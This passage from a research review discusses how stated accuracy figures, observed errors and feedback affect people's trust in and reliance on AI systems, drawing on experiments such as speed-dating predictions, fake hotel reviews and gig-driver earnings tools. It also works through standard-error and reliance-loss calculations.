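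Yin and colleagues therefore looked at whether people had been comparing their own score with the model's accuracy and, if so, whether they had used its stated or observed accuracy. They picked out the 176 people whose own score was between the two. For example, someone might have scored 65% when the model's stated accuracy was 60% and its observed accuracy was 80%. If that person had compared their score with the stated figure, they should have followed the model less after the feedback, because their own score was higher.

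These people tended to follow the model more. Among those who had read 60%, the switch fraction rose by 15 points in the group without the bonus and 11 points in the group with it. The increases were even larger among those who had read 70%, but there were only 30 such people, so chance could explain them. This pattern fits the idea that people compare their own score with the model's on the same cases.

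One exception came in the second experiment, where some people read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55% and scored even lower themselves. The model had still beaten them, so they should have followed it more in the second half, but they did not clearly do so. The large gap between the stated and observed accuracy may have made them doubt it.

A more recent experiment on hiring supports the idea that disappointed expectations reduce trust. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to judge six job applicants using CVs and an AI system's ratings. Three ratings were accurate, and three put the applicant's suitability 40% too low. When the ratings were inaccurate, participants trusted the system less and departed further from its ratings. The degree to which a rating violated their expectations statistically accounted for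 the whole drop in trust and part of the change in behaviour.

The researchers measured expectations rather than manipulating them, so this does not prove that broken expectations caused the loss of trust. They had also preregistered a different explanation and settled on this one while writing the paper. It does fit the exception in the speed-dating data, since a stated accuracy of 90% leads people to expect good performance, and a poor record then falls short of that.

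The evidence that people compare themselves with the model is exploratory too. Everyone in these experiments received feedback, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the increase in how often people followed the model. The feedback screen also showed people their own score together with the model's, which encourages a comparison that most real products don't offer. The third experiment shows that the model's score mattered, but not that people compared it with their own.

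If people do make this comparison, it may help explain why the 75% figure had no clear effect in He and colleagues' loan experiment, where participants were not told their own score. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make some predictions before they use a system, so they can see how good they are at the task. This might lead people to follow a good system more often, though it might not improve their decisions.

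### How much can 20 cases show?

A score observed on 20 cases is not a very reliable guide to a model's accuracy, so people have less reason to respond to it as they do. The usual measure of how much such a score varies by chance is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model that is right with probability p on each of n independent cases. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error on 20 cases is √(0.8 × 0.2/20) = √0.008, or about 0.09.

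The standard error is therefore about 9 percentage points. If many people each tried this model on 20 random cases, about one in five would see it score 70% or less, and another one in five would see it score 90% or more. Some would conclude the model was mediocre and others that it was excellent.

Halving the error takes four times as many cases, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. To bring it down to 3 points for this model, a user would need to see about 178 cases and find out the right answer to each.

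A person's own score is just as uncertain. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a standard error of about 11 points on 20 cases. If the two scores vary independently, the difference between this person's score and the 80% model's has a standard error of about 14 points. The true difference is 20 points, so the model will usually score higher, but the margin will vary a lot. The self-test that Yin and colleagues recommend would have to be fairly long to give people a good idea of how they compare with the model.

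The stated figure often comes from a much larger sample than the cases a user has seen. Suppose a model was right on 450 of 500 test cases, giving a stated accuracy of 90%, and a user then sees it get 16 of 20 right. If the user's cases are of the same kind as the test cases, the best estimate combines the two sets, which gives 466 right out of 520, or 89.6%. Those 20 cases should therefore hardly change the user's opinion of the model.

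But people should not always trust the larger sample. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 55% or less on 20 random cases less than once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who sees such a score has good reason to think the stated figure does not apply to their cases, just as it did not apply to those of Workado's customers.

A score on 20 cases is weak evidence for choosing between 80% and 90% accuracy, but a score of 55% is strong evidence that the true accuracy isn't 90%. On this view, participants who saw a score of 55% were sensible to ignore the stated 90%. Rechkemmer and Yin call the heavy reliance on observed accuracy potentially irrational, but that criticism applies better to small gaps between stated and observed accuracy than to the large ones they tested.

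Even in the first experiment, where the observed score was 80%, people may have been partly right to give the stated figure less weight after feedback. Before the feedback, they might have thought they were better than a 70% model. Someone who learns that they were right only 55% of the time would do better by following either a 70% model or a 95% one, so it no longer matters much which figure is correct.

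People also draw conclusions from even shorter records. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), 900 people looked at records of eight successes and failures and decided each time whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same 24 records, but some people believed the records showed an AI model's stock market predictions, some a human forecaster's predictions and some the results of dice rolls. The number of past successes influenced people most when they thought the forecaster was human, less when they thought it was an AI and least when they thought the records came from dice.

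If a source is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy over eight cases has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Psychologists call the tendency to see a small sample as highly representative of its population the "law of small numbers". This study can't show whether people made that mistake about AI, because a forecaster's past successes are some evidence of skill and should have some effect. But it suggests that people may treat an AI system's early results more as signs of ability than as chance.

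### When nobody supplies the score

In the speed-dating experiments, it was unusually easy for participants to know how accurate the system had been, because the researchers counted its right and wrong predictions and showed them the total. People who use the skin app don't get a total like this.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much feedback affects whether people accept a chatbot's advice. Participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted advice from a chatbot with a consistently good record 67% of the time, and from one with a consistently bad record 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively,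 and the chatbot's record made no reliable difference.

Feedback did not always stop people from relying on an inaccurate chatbot, either. In the first of the four experiments, 61% of participants accepted the chatbot's answer to the final question even though it had been wrong on all four earlier ones and they had learned the right answer each time. They had felt particularly unsure about the final question. A bad record may deter people less when they have little confidence in their own answer.

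Jones and colleagues gave no accuracy figure, so their study can't show whether one would have helped. A stated figure plausibly matters more when users can't judge results for themselves, because they have little else to go on. If the figure was wrong, they would also find it harder to discover the error.

The hiring experiment shows that people sometimes notice errors without being given an accuracy figure, because its participants could compare each rating with a CV. In another experiment, people could also check the AI's recommendations themselves, but the way the researchers stated its accuracy still mattered. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 people to classify 60 images of fictitious tissue samples with an AI system's help. The instructions gave them a rule they could check by eye, such as that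 a sample with more dark cells than light ones showed disease.

One group read that the system was 80% correct, another that it was 20% wrong, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The "20% wrong" wording reduced people's tendency to follow incorrect recommendations more than the "80% correct" wording did. Hunsicker, König and Langer had found that such wording slightly affected trust, whereas in this study it affected how people acted on the system's advice.

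None of these newer studies repeats the test by Yin and colleagues, which varied stated and observed accuracy independently. Jones and colleagues note that earlier research on persuasion by language models had not systematically varied either one. The best evidence on how the two combine to affect trust therefore still comes from experiments published in 2019 and 2022, which used simple classifiers.

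Those experiments were large and produced similar results, but they used the same task and website and had one researcher in common. Speed dating is a low-stakes subject, and participants were poor judges of it. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, their first guesses in the first half were right only 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance. People who were good at a task, or thought they were, might respond differently to a model's score. Participants also had to make their own guess before seeing each prediction, which few apps require.

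The sessions were also short, with a median of about 17 minutes in the 2022 experiment. Someone who uses a system for months could see far more than 20 results, but would also forget some and might remember a few striking mistakes better than many routine successes. Yin and colleagues left open how long it takes people to notice that a system is much less accurate in practice than stated.

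## When does performance information raise trust too far, and when does it put people off?

An accuracy figure can raise trust too far if people respond to the presence of a number instead of its value. It can put people off if it leads them to expect more than the system delivers. The evidence that a figure raises trust regardless of its value comes mainly from one experiment, and a larger one suggests the opposite. Visible errors clearly reduce trust, but there is much less evidence that stating an accuracy figure makes the loss worse.

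### When a useless figure raises trust

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by other workers. Each participant judged 20 reviews and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. People who worked alone were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. A simple classifier correctly classified about 87% of the reviews held back from its training.

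In Lai and Tan's study, some participants saw the classifier's prediction with each review, and others also read that the classifier had "an accuracy of approximately 87%". Participants gave the right answer 61.9% of the time without this statement and 74.6% of the time with it. They did better because they followed the predictions more often. Lai and Tan call how often people followed the predictions "trust", though it measures reliance.

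Other groups read a false accuracy figure of 70%, 60% or 50% for the same predictions. People who read 50% had good reason to ignore the classifier, but they followed it more often than people who had read no figure. Reliance fell only slightly as the stated figure dropped from 87% to 50%.

The extra reliance helped these participants, because the classifier was in fact right 87% of the time. Even if the 50% figure had been true, they would have lost little, since they were guessing anyway. But someone who is good at a task would make more mistakes by following a system that is right only half the time.

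Lai and Tan also tried adding a plain explanation to the low figures. When people read that 50% accuracy "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times", they followed the predictions about 10% less often than when they saw the percentage alone. How often they followed them was no longer detectably different from people who had seen no figure. The explanation seems to have helped them notice that 50% is a poor score. Lai and Tan added it only to the 50% and 60% figures, so it isn't clear how it would affect the response to a high one.

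Another result suggests that people may respond to added detail of any kind. One group saw randomly chosen words highlighted in each review, which could not help them judge the prediction. They followed 73.4% of the predictions, significantly more than people who saw the prediction alone. When the highlights marked the words that mattered most to the classifier, people followed 78.7%, about the same as when they were told the 87% accuracy. An accuracy figure may work partly like the random highlights, by making a prediction look more carefully produced.

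*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) describes an older psychology experiment with a similar result. People were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. When granting the request was a bigger burden, however, they paid attention to the content of the reason. A meaningless accuracy figure might likewise have less influence on a serious decision, but Lai and Tan did not vary the stakes.

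### Why a low figure did nothing in the speed-dating experiment

In the first speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, people who had read a low accuracy figure behaved much like those who had read none. The two experiments' results differed even though both recruited Mechanical Turk workers for a difficult choice between two answers and repeated the figure beside every prediction. In both, the predictions' actual accuracy was also higher than the low figures, so none of these shared features can explain the difference.

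The order of events might explain why the results of the two tasks differed. In the speed-dating task, participants made their own guess before they saw the model's prediction. Someone who has already chosen an answer needs a reason to change it, and an accuracy of 60% is a weak one. In the review task, participants could see the prediction before they had made up their minds, so they could follow it without admitting a mistake.

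The wording also differed. Yin and colleagues wrote that the model had been right for 60% of the people in a large data set. This makes clear what the percentage refers to, so it is closer to Lai and Tan's "correct 5 out of 10 times" than to their "an accuracy of approximately 50%". When Lai and Tan used the "5 out of 10" wording, their low figure had no detectable effect either. Wording is a more convincing explanation than the order of events, because Lai and Tan varied the wording within their own experiment and nobody has tested the order in this way.

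Chance may have played a part too. Lai and Tan had 80 people in each group, while the speed-dating experiment had about 200, so the larger experiment was more likely to detect any effect of low figures.

A bare accuracy percentage sometimes seems to increase reliance, whatever its value. In the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, people who watched a video about a model's accuracy followed the model more often, regardless of the figure. But in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, a figure of 75% made no clear difference.

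An accuracy figure may add little when people already have other help. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), a follow-up with the same hotel reviews, some participants read that the classifier was about 86% accurate. Their screen already showed its prediction, coloured highlights for the words behind it and optional guidelines for spotting fakes. This group gave the most correct answers, but it did not do significantly better than groups with the same help and no accuracy statement.

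This does not contradict the earlier result, because people had other reasons to follow the classifier. In the 2019 experiment, participants answered 72.5% correctly with highlights and no figure, close to the 74.6% they reached with the figure. Participants in the follow-up had also completed a tutorial that showed them the right answer and the classifier's prediction for ten example reviews. The classifier happened to be right about all ten, so 86% may even have slightly disappointed them. The follow-up measured only correct answers, so it can't show whether the figure changed how often people followed the predictions.

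### How a figure could put people off

Some of the IBM designers feared that accuracy figures would deter users. The argument is that a figure sets an expectation, and when a visible error breaks it, trust falls further than the error warrants. Suppose a user of the skin app reads "90% accurate" and takes this to mean the app is nearly always right. If one of the first ten results turns out to be wrong, the app has been as accurate as stated, but the user may feel misled and delete it.

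There is good evidence that trust depends on the errors people see. In the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, 327 people labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then saw the same tweets with a classifier's labels. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the group. Average trust scores were 2.7 to 3.0 for the best classifier, 2.2 to 2.6 for the middle one and 1.9 to 2.0 for the worst. Highlighting words to explain the labels did not raise these scores in any group, and sometimes lowered them.

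The worst classifier always gave the opposite answer to the best one, so a user could have done very well by reversing its labels, but participants still found it less predictable. Papenmeier and colleagues think that errors reduce trust through an "expectation mismatch", a term from earlier research for when a system does not do what the user expected. People should trust a 76% accurate classifier less than a 97% accurate one, so the drop in trust does not show that they overreacted.

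Researchers who study algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, make the stronger claim that people overreact to errors by algorithms. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that people judge an algorithm's mistakes, even minor ones, more harshly than a human adviser's. The comparison with a human gives a standard for how much a mistake should reduce trust. The paper also cites research that found the opposite, with people preferring an algorithm's judgement to a human's.

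People may react badly to an algorithm's errors whether or not they have read an accuracy figure, so algorithm aversion does not by itself show that the figures are harmful. If a high figure backfires, people who read it and then see poor results should end up trusting the system less than people who read a low one. In the speed-dating experiments, a high figure lost some or all of its advantage after the model scored 55%, but it did not reduce trust below the level seen with a low figure.

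### Do people overreact to errors?

Anthis and colleagues measured how an AI tool's errors affected what people would pay to use it. Their 577 US participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed one, three or five times, depending on the group, and participants then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors. Next, they could pay to use the tool on new diagrams and would earn $0.50 each time it succeeded.

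Participants named the most they would pay for each attempt. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. A bid affects only whether someone buys, not what they pay, so people do best by bidding what they think the attempt is worth.

The bids can be compared with the average winnings from a tool that went on succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration:

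| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Average winnings per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

As the researchers expected, people bid less for tools that made more errors. The tool with five errors was worth 20 cents less than the tool with one, but the average bid for it was only 6 cents lower. People undervalued the best tool the most and bid close to the right value for the worst. By this measure, they responded too little to the difference between tools.

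The low bids could have ordinary explanations. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's. Some people dislike gambling even when the odds are good, and ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate. But the experiment can't rule out algorithm aversion, because every participant saw at least one error. If most of the loss of trust comes from the first mistake, that could explain why people bid only 27 cents for a tool that had succeeded nine times out of ten.

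Anthis and colleagues also tested whether some errors put people off more than others. The tool failed on the simplest diagrams in half the groups and on the most complex ones in the other half. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because a system that fails at something easy seems harder to predict. *How Accurate Does It Feel* had reported that people thought a classifier was less accurate when it made mistakes on easy cases.

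The average bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But easy failures lowered people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them. Confidence scores in the speed-dating task similarly changed people's beliefs without clearly changing their behavior.

People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI may be an exception. Among them, those who saw five easy failures bid less than those who saw five hard ones. They also bid about 9 cents less than people who followed AI closely and had seen the same failures. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming, but these participants may be the most like first-time users of an AI product.

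### Errors that users have to correct

People may also think a system is less accurate than it is because its errors make work for them. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong. Others also had to fix the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections.

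The system was correct for 80% of the photographs in every group. People who fixed its errors gave lower estimates of its accuracy and trusted it less than people who did not, even when its accuracy improved from 70% in the first round to 90% in the last. Both effects were small, accounting for about 4% and 5% of the variation between participants. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember errors better when they have to correct them.

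The people who made corrections also believed they were teaching the system, so either the correcting or the belief could have mattered. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tried to separate the two in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. The researchers kept data from two of the original groups and added two new ones, for a total of 107 people. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference.

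The evidence on correcting errors was weaker than before. The paper's abstract reports that correcting errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. People who corrected errors did view the system's change over time more negatively. Because the experiment reused earlier data, it is not an independent test of the original finding.

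More strikingly, people's impressions changed while the system's accuracy did not. In the experiment with photographs, estimates fell between the first round and the third, although the system was right 80% of the time throughout. In two further experiments, with 144 Mechanical Turk workers and 94 computer science students, a system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Its accuracy also stayed at 80%, but people thought it was improving. Correcting its output made no detectable difference in either experiment.

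Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference arose because a missed face is plainly an error, while people can disagree about which words show that a passage is about history. The text system also listed the words behind each answer, which may have made its reasoning seem more sensible over time. Either way, users' impressions did not reliably track whether the system was getting better or worse. Participants were not shown a running count of right and wrong results, which might have corrected those impressions.

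### Answers people resist whatever the figure

A high accuracy figure may also fail to persuade people who dislike what the system tells them. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector with an accuracy of either 54% or 89%. The researchers analysed data from only the 373 people who passed attention checks, which included recalling the accuracy figure.

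The detector gave its verdict on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants answered on the same scale. When it called an account a lie, their answers were on average 17.0 points out of 100 closer to "true" than its verdict if it was 89% accurate, and 21.8 points closer if it was 54% accurate. When it called an account true, their answers were closer to "lie" than its verdict by 2.7 points at 89% accuracy and 7.8 points at 54%. Higher accuracy therefore made people accept both kinds of verdict more readily, but they still resisted verdicts of lying much more than verdicts of truth.

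When the detector called an account false, people's answers were further from its verdict the higher its confidence was. This is partly to be expected, because even someone who always answered "not sure" would be furthest from the most confident verdicts. But when the detector called an account true, people's answers were not significantly further from its verdict at higher confidence. Something about accusations in particular seems to have put people off. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people generally assume others are honest, and that calling someone a liar has negative social consequences.

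Participants also overrated themselves. After the task, they compared their performance with the detector's on a scale from 1 (the detector was better) to 10 (they were better). Those with the 89% accurate detector remembered its accuracy but still gave an average of 5.95, slightly in their own favour, although laypeople usually detect lies no better than chance. He and colleagues had guessed that overconfidence kept people from using the 75% figure in their study, but had not measured overconfidence.

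People who had the accurate detector's help did worse than the detector alone because they trusted it too little. They scored 0.76 at separating truth from lies, while the detector scored 0.90. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a more "true" rating than a randomly chosen lie.

### Preparing people for errors

If broken expectations put people off, telling them in advance that a system makes mistakes should help. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested this in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* with an email assistant that detects meeting requests. Before using it, people might see an indicator of its expected accuracy, examples of how it recognises a request, or a control for adjusting its decisions. According to Mohanty's (2020) summary, *Will you accept an imperfect AI?*, all three helped to preserve users' satisfaction.

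This is nearly the opposite of what the IBM designers feared. But people have expectations whether or not they see a figure, and these are often too high. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* notes that earlier work had linked inflated expectations to lower acceptance of AI systems. An honest figure can lower expectations that are too high, whereas an inflated one would raise them further.

Mohanty reports that users perceived false alarms and missed requests differently even when overall accuracy was the same. Users can learn from an accuracy figure how many errors to expect, but not how many will be unnecessary suggestions, which they can dismiss with a click, and how many will be missed requests, which may cause them to miss a meeting.

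The control may also have helped by letting people change how the system behaves, which may make its remaining mistakes easier to accept, whereas having to fix mistakes may feel like a chore. The 2026 paper by Honeycutt and colleagues cites earlier research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output even slightly.

### What happens over a week of use

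Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour, but *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) followed 51 gig drivers for ride and food-delivery platforms such as Uber and DoorDash over seven days of work. A tool recommended when each driver should work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers could compare the estimate with their actual earnings every day, and the result mattered to them.

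Drivers trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it had estimated. The difference in trust started at about half a point on a five-point scale and narrowed over time. When they felt this way, they were also about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool the next day. In interviews, three of seven drivers said their first day or two had affected how willing they were to follow the schedule for the rest of the study.

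Disappointment seems to have affected drivers' trust more than error itself. An estimate that is $50 too low is as inaccurate as one that is $50 too high, but early in the study, trust tended to be higher the more a driver's earnings exceeded the estimate. If the same is true elsewhere, a company could win trust by understating how well its system performs, but that trust would be no better calibrated.

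One of the tool's four versions gave a single figure for the week's earnings, and another gave a range from a bad week to a good one. Before trying the tool, drivers who saw a range trusted it more than those who saw a single figure, with an average of 4.18 out of 5 against 3.34. The researchers had expected the range to reduce trust because they thought it would draw attention to possible errors. By the end of the week, there was no significant difference in trust.

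A third version gave the range with more cautious wording, describing what a driver following the schedule would earn on average rather than what "you will earn". Drivers who saw this version reported less trust than those who saw the plain range, but they were more likely to keep relying on the tool than those who saw a single figure. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cautious wording may have given drivers more realistic expectations, so they lost interest less easily.

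The evidence for this is limited. Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, and the researchers counted anyone who missed the next day's survey as having stopped relying on the tool. The result may therefore reflect who stayed in the study as much as who followed the advice. The estimates were also of earnings, not of the tool's accuracy. Still, the study gives some reason to think that admitting uncertainty helps to keep people using a tool, and no reason to think that it drives them away.

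### When each outcome is likely

The table lists the conditions under which trust is likely to rise too far or fall too low. The ratings reflect the number and size of the studies and whether their results agree.

| Condition | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The stated figure is much higher than the system's accuracy on the user's cases, and the user cannot see the errors | Too much reliance | Fairly strong: large speed-dating experiments agree, but they used one task |
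| The figure is low, and appears as a bare percentage beside each prediction | More reliance than with no figure | Weak: one experiment, with conflicting results elsewhere |
| People see more errors | Less trust or use | Strong: similar results across several tasks |
| People see an error after reading a high figure | The figure loses influence, but trust does not end up lower than with a low figure | Moderate: speed-dating experiments only |
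| People see a few errors | Trust falls further than it should | Mixed: research on algorithm aversion supports this, but bids for the diagram tool did not clearly do so |
| Users must correct obvious errors themselves | They underestimate accuracy | Weak: clear in 2020, but not in the 2026 extension |
| The system makes an accusation | People resist it even if the system is accurate | Moderate: one experiment, with a large difference |
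| People learn about likely errors or uncertainty before they start | Less disappointment, and perhaps longer use | Weak to moderate: two studies, one of them small |

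## Does knowing the accuracy lead to better decisions?

Knowing a system's accuracy can improve decisions if the system is more accurate than the user and seeing the figure leads the user to follow the system more often. But an overall figure is the same for every output, so users can't tell from it which outputs are wrong, and this limits the benefit.

### What one figure can do

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions, sees a model's answer to each and can switch to it. Alone, the person is right with probability h. The model is right with probability a. When the two disagree, the person switches in a share s of cases, regardless of who is right. The person's final accuracy is then:

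h + s(a − h)

To prove this, let u be the share of all cases in which only the model is right, and v the share in which only the person is right. Cases where both are right add equally to the model's accuracy a and the person's accuracy h, so a − h = u − v. If the person switches to the model's answer in a share s of disagreements, they gain su right answers and lose sv, for a net gain of s(u − v) = s(a − h).

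In the speed-dating experiments, typical values were h = 62.8% and a = 80%. Someone who switches in 40% of disagreements gets 62.8 + 0.40 × 17.2 = 69.7% of answers right. If an accuracy figure persuades them to switch in 50%, they get 71.4% right, a gain of only 1.7 percentage points from a fairly large change in behaviour. If they always followed the model, they would get 80% right.

If the model is worse than the person, the same rise in trust makes the person's decisions less accurate. With a model that is right 55% of the time, switching to the model's answer in 40% of disagreements lowers the person's accuracy from 62.8% to 59.7%, and switching in 50% lowers it to 58.9%.

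Because s ranges from 0 to 1, the final accuracy always lies between the person's and the model's. On these assumptions, an overall accuracy figure can at most help people decide whether to leave the task to the system.

The formula can also account for the benefit of the accuracy statement in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. Scores would have risen from 61.9% to 74.6% if the statement had raised s from 0.30 to 0.65 without making anyone better at spotting the classifier's mistakes. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out more generally that an intervention can raise accuracy just by making people follow more advice.

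People often don't delegate to an AI even when its stated accuracy suggests they should. In an experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles, and the screen gave the AI's past accuracy as about 76%. They got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI did as well as stated, they would have got about 76% by copying every answer. Everyone saw the accuracy figure, so the experiment can't show whether seeing it helped.

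### Do people switch in the right cases?

The formula assumes that people switch without regard to who is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this assumption with more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting faked videos and predicting rearrests, and the participants included doctors as well as lay people.

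On average, only the AI was right in 21% of cases, and only the person was right in 13%. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly kept their own answer either way.

These averages make it possible to compare what people did with other ways of settling the same disagreements:

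| Way of settling disagreements | Gain over working alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Switching as often as people did, but at random | 2.3 |
| Tossing a coin | 4.0 |
| What people did | 4.5 |
| Always following the AI | 8 |
| Always choosing whoever is right | 21 |

People gained about twice as much by choosing when to switch as they would have by switching at random equally often. But they switched so seldom that they did little better than a coin toss, and always following the AI would have helped them more. An accuracy figure could at best have persuaded them to always follow it, which would have gained them 8 points. To gain the other 13 points, they would have had to recognise the AI's mistakes.

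The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the hotel-review data, people could have done well just by following the classifier more often. In a dataset of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, Berger and colleagues found that participants already took advice about as readily as they should. To do much better, they would have needed to get better at telling when the AI was right.

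### Comparing the figure with one's own confidence

An overall accuracy figure can indirectly help people decide whether to accept an individual output. People often know which of their own answers are guesses, and they can follow the system on those.

Suppose someone is sure of their answer in 40% of cases and right in 95% of those, but guesses in the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. Alone, they are right 68% of the time (38% + 30%). If a model is right 80% of the time in both groups, always following it brings them to 80%. Following it only when they would otherwise guess brings them to 86% (38% + 48%), which is better than either could do alone. To choose this strategy, they need to know that the model's accuracy is between 50% and 95%, which they can learn from an overall figure. The gain would be smaller if the model also did worse on the cases they find hard, as it often might.

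People seem to use their own confidence in this way. In the visual-puzzle experiment, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This helps only if their confidence is justified, and it wasn't for the people who overrated themselves relative to the AI lie detector.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) gives some evidence from radiologists, who were right 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it. Those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more, as did those who were less accurate without AI. These are correlations among specialists, so they don't prove that teaching lay users about their own accuracy would help. But users need to know both their own accuracy and the system's to compare the two, and most products could supply only the system's.

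### Following too little or following the wrong outputs

When people make poor decisions with an AI system, it may be because they follow it too often or too seldom, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure how much each problem worsens decisions.

Like the switch fraction, their measure of reliance covers only cases where the person and the AI disagree. They compare the person's score with a benchmark, which is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. The baseline is the score from always following the AI's answer or always following the person's, whichever is higher.

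The researchers also calculate the best score an ideal decision-maker could get if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The gap between the benchmark and this restricted score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between the restricted score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

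For example, suppose a person answers 100 questions and disagrees with the AI on 30, of which the AI is right on 20 and the person on 10. The person has 70 right answers alone, and the AI has 80. Suppose also that the questions contain enough information for an ideal decision-maker to see who is right every time, so the benchmark is 90. The table shows what happens if the real person switches at random:

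| Switches in 30 disagreements | Right answers | Best score with that many switches | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 74 | 82 | 8 | 8 |
| 21 | 77 | 89 | 1 | 12 |
| 30 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

If an accuracy figure leads the person to switch 21 times instead of 12, it removes nearly all the reliance loss. But the person gets only three more answers right, because they still can't tell which advice to take. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 10 here, to compare experiments.

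In the last row, always following the AI counts as over-reliance only because the example assumes that someone could tell which answers were wrong. If the questions gave no clue to this, the benchmark would fall to 80, and always following the AI would be the right choice. Scoring in hindsight would still count 10 of those 30 switches as over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team confirmed that people followed the AI too often but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues conclude that adjusting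 people's general trust in the AI, for instance by making sure they understand how accurate it is, may not solve this problem.

In their analysis of Lai and Tan's data, by contrast, always following the classifier would have outperformed the participants in every group. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by also considering the participants' own judgements, so performance on that task depended almost entirely on whether people followed the classifier.

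In the same data, people who read the classifier's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of influential words, but the two groups had similar reliance losses. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people work out when the classifier was likely to be better than they were. It isn't obvious how a constant figure could do this, unless people compared it with their confidence in each answer. The two groups' scores were also close, so the difference may not be reliable.

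### Telling people about a system's limits

A description of where a system fails might show people which outputs to doubt, even if an overall accuracy figure can't. Ventura and colleagues tested this by varying what five groups of participants learned about the skin-cancer classifier besides its overall accuracy. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw two confident ones, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal.

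The warning made people trust the predictions more. Over the 15 cases, average trust was 73.1 out of 100 in the group that learned about the limits and 66.8 in the group that saw no examples. The group that learned about the limits also rated the predictions' accuracy 5.9 points higher. Both differences stayed close to 6 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI. A broader questionnaire about trust in the system, given after the task, showed no clear difference with the same adjustment.

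Perhaps the warning raised trust because people took it as a sign of honesty, as the gig drivers may have done when they saw a range of earnings. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

The researchers also tested how well calibrated people's trust was, by measuring the distance between their ratings and six measures of the classifier's performance, including its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases each person saw. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the limits made a significant difference to calibration for three of the six measures when people rated their trust, and for four when they estimated accuracy. No other change to the introduction had such a consistent effect. But an increase of 6 points brings ratings closer to a measure only if they were too low before, so whether it improves calibration depends on which measure one uses.

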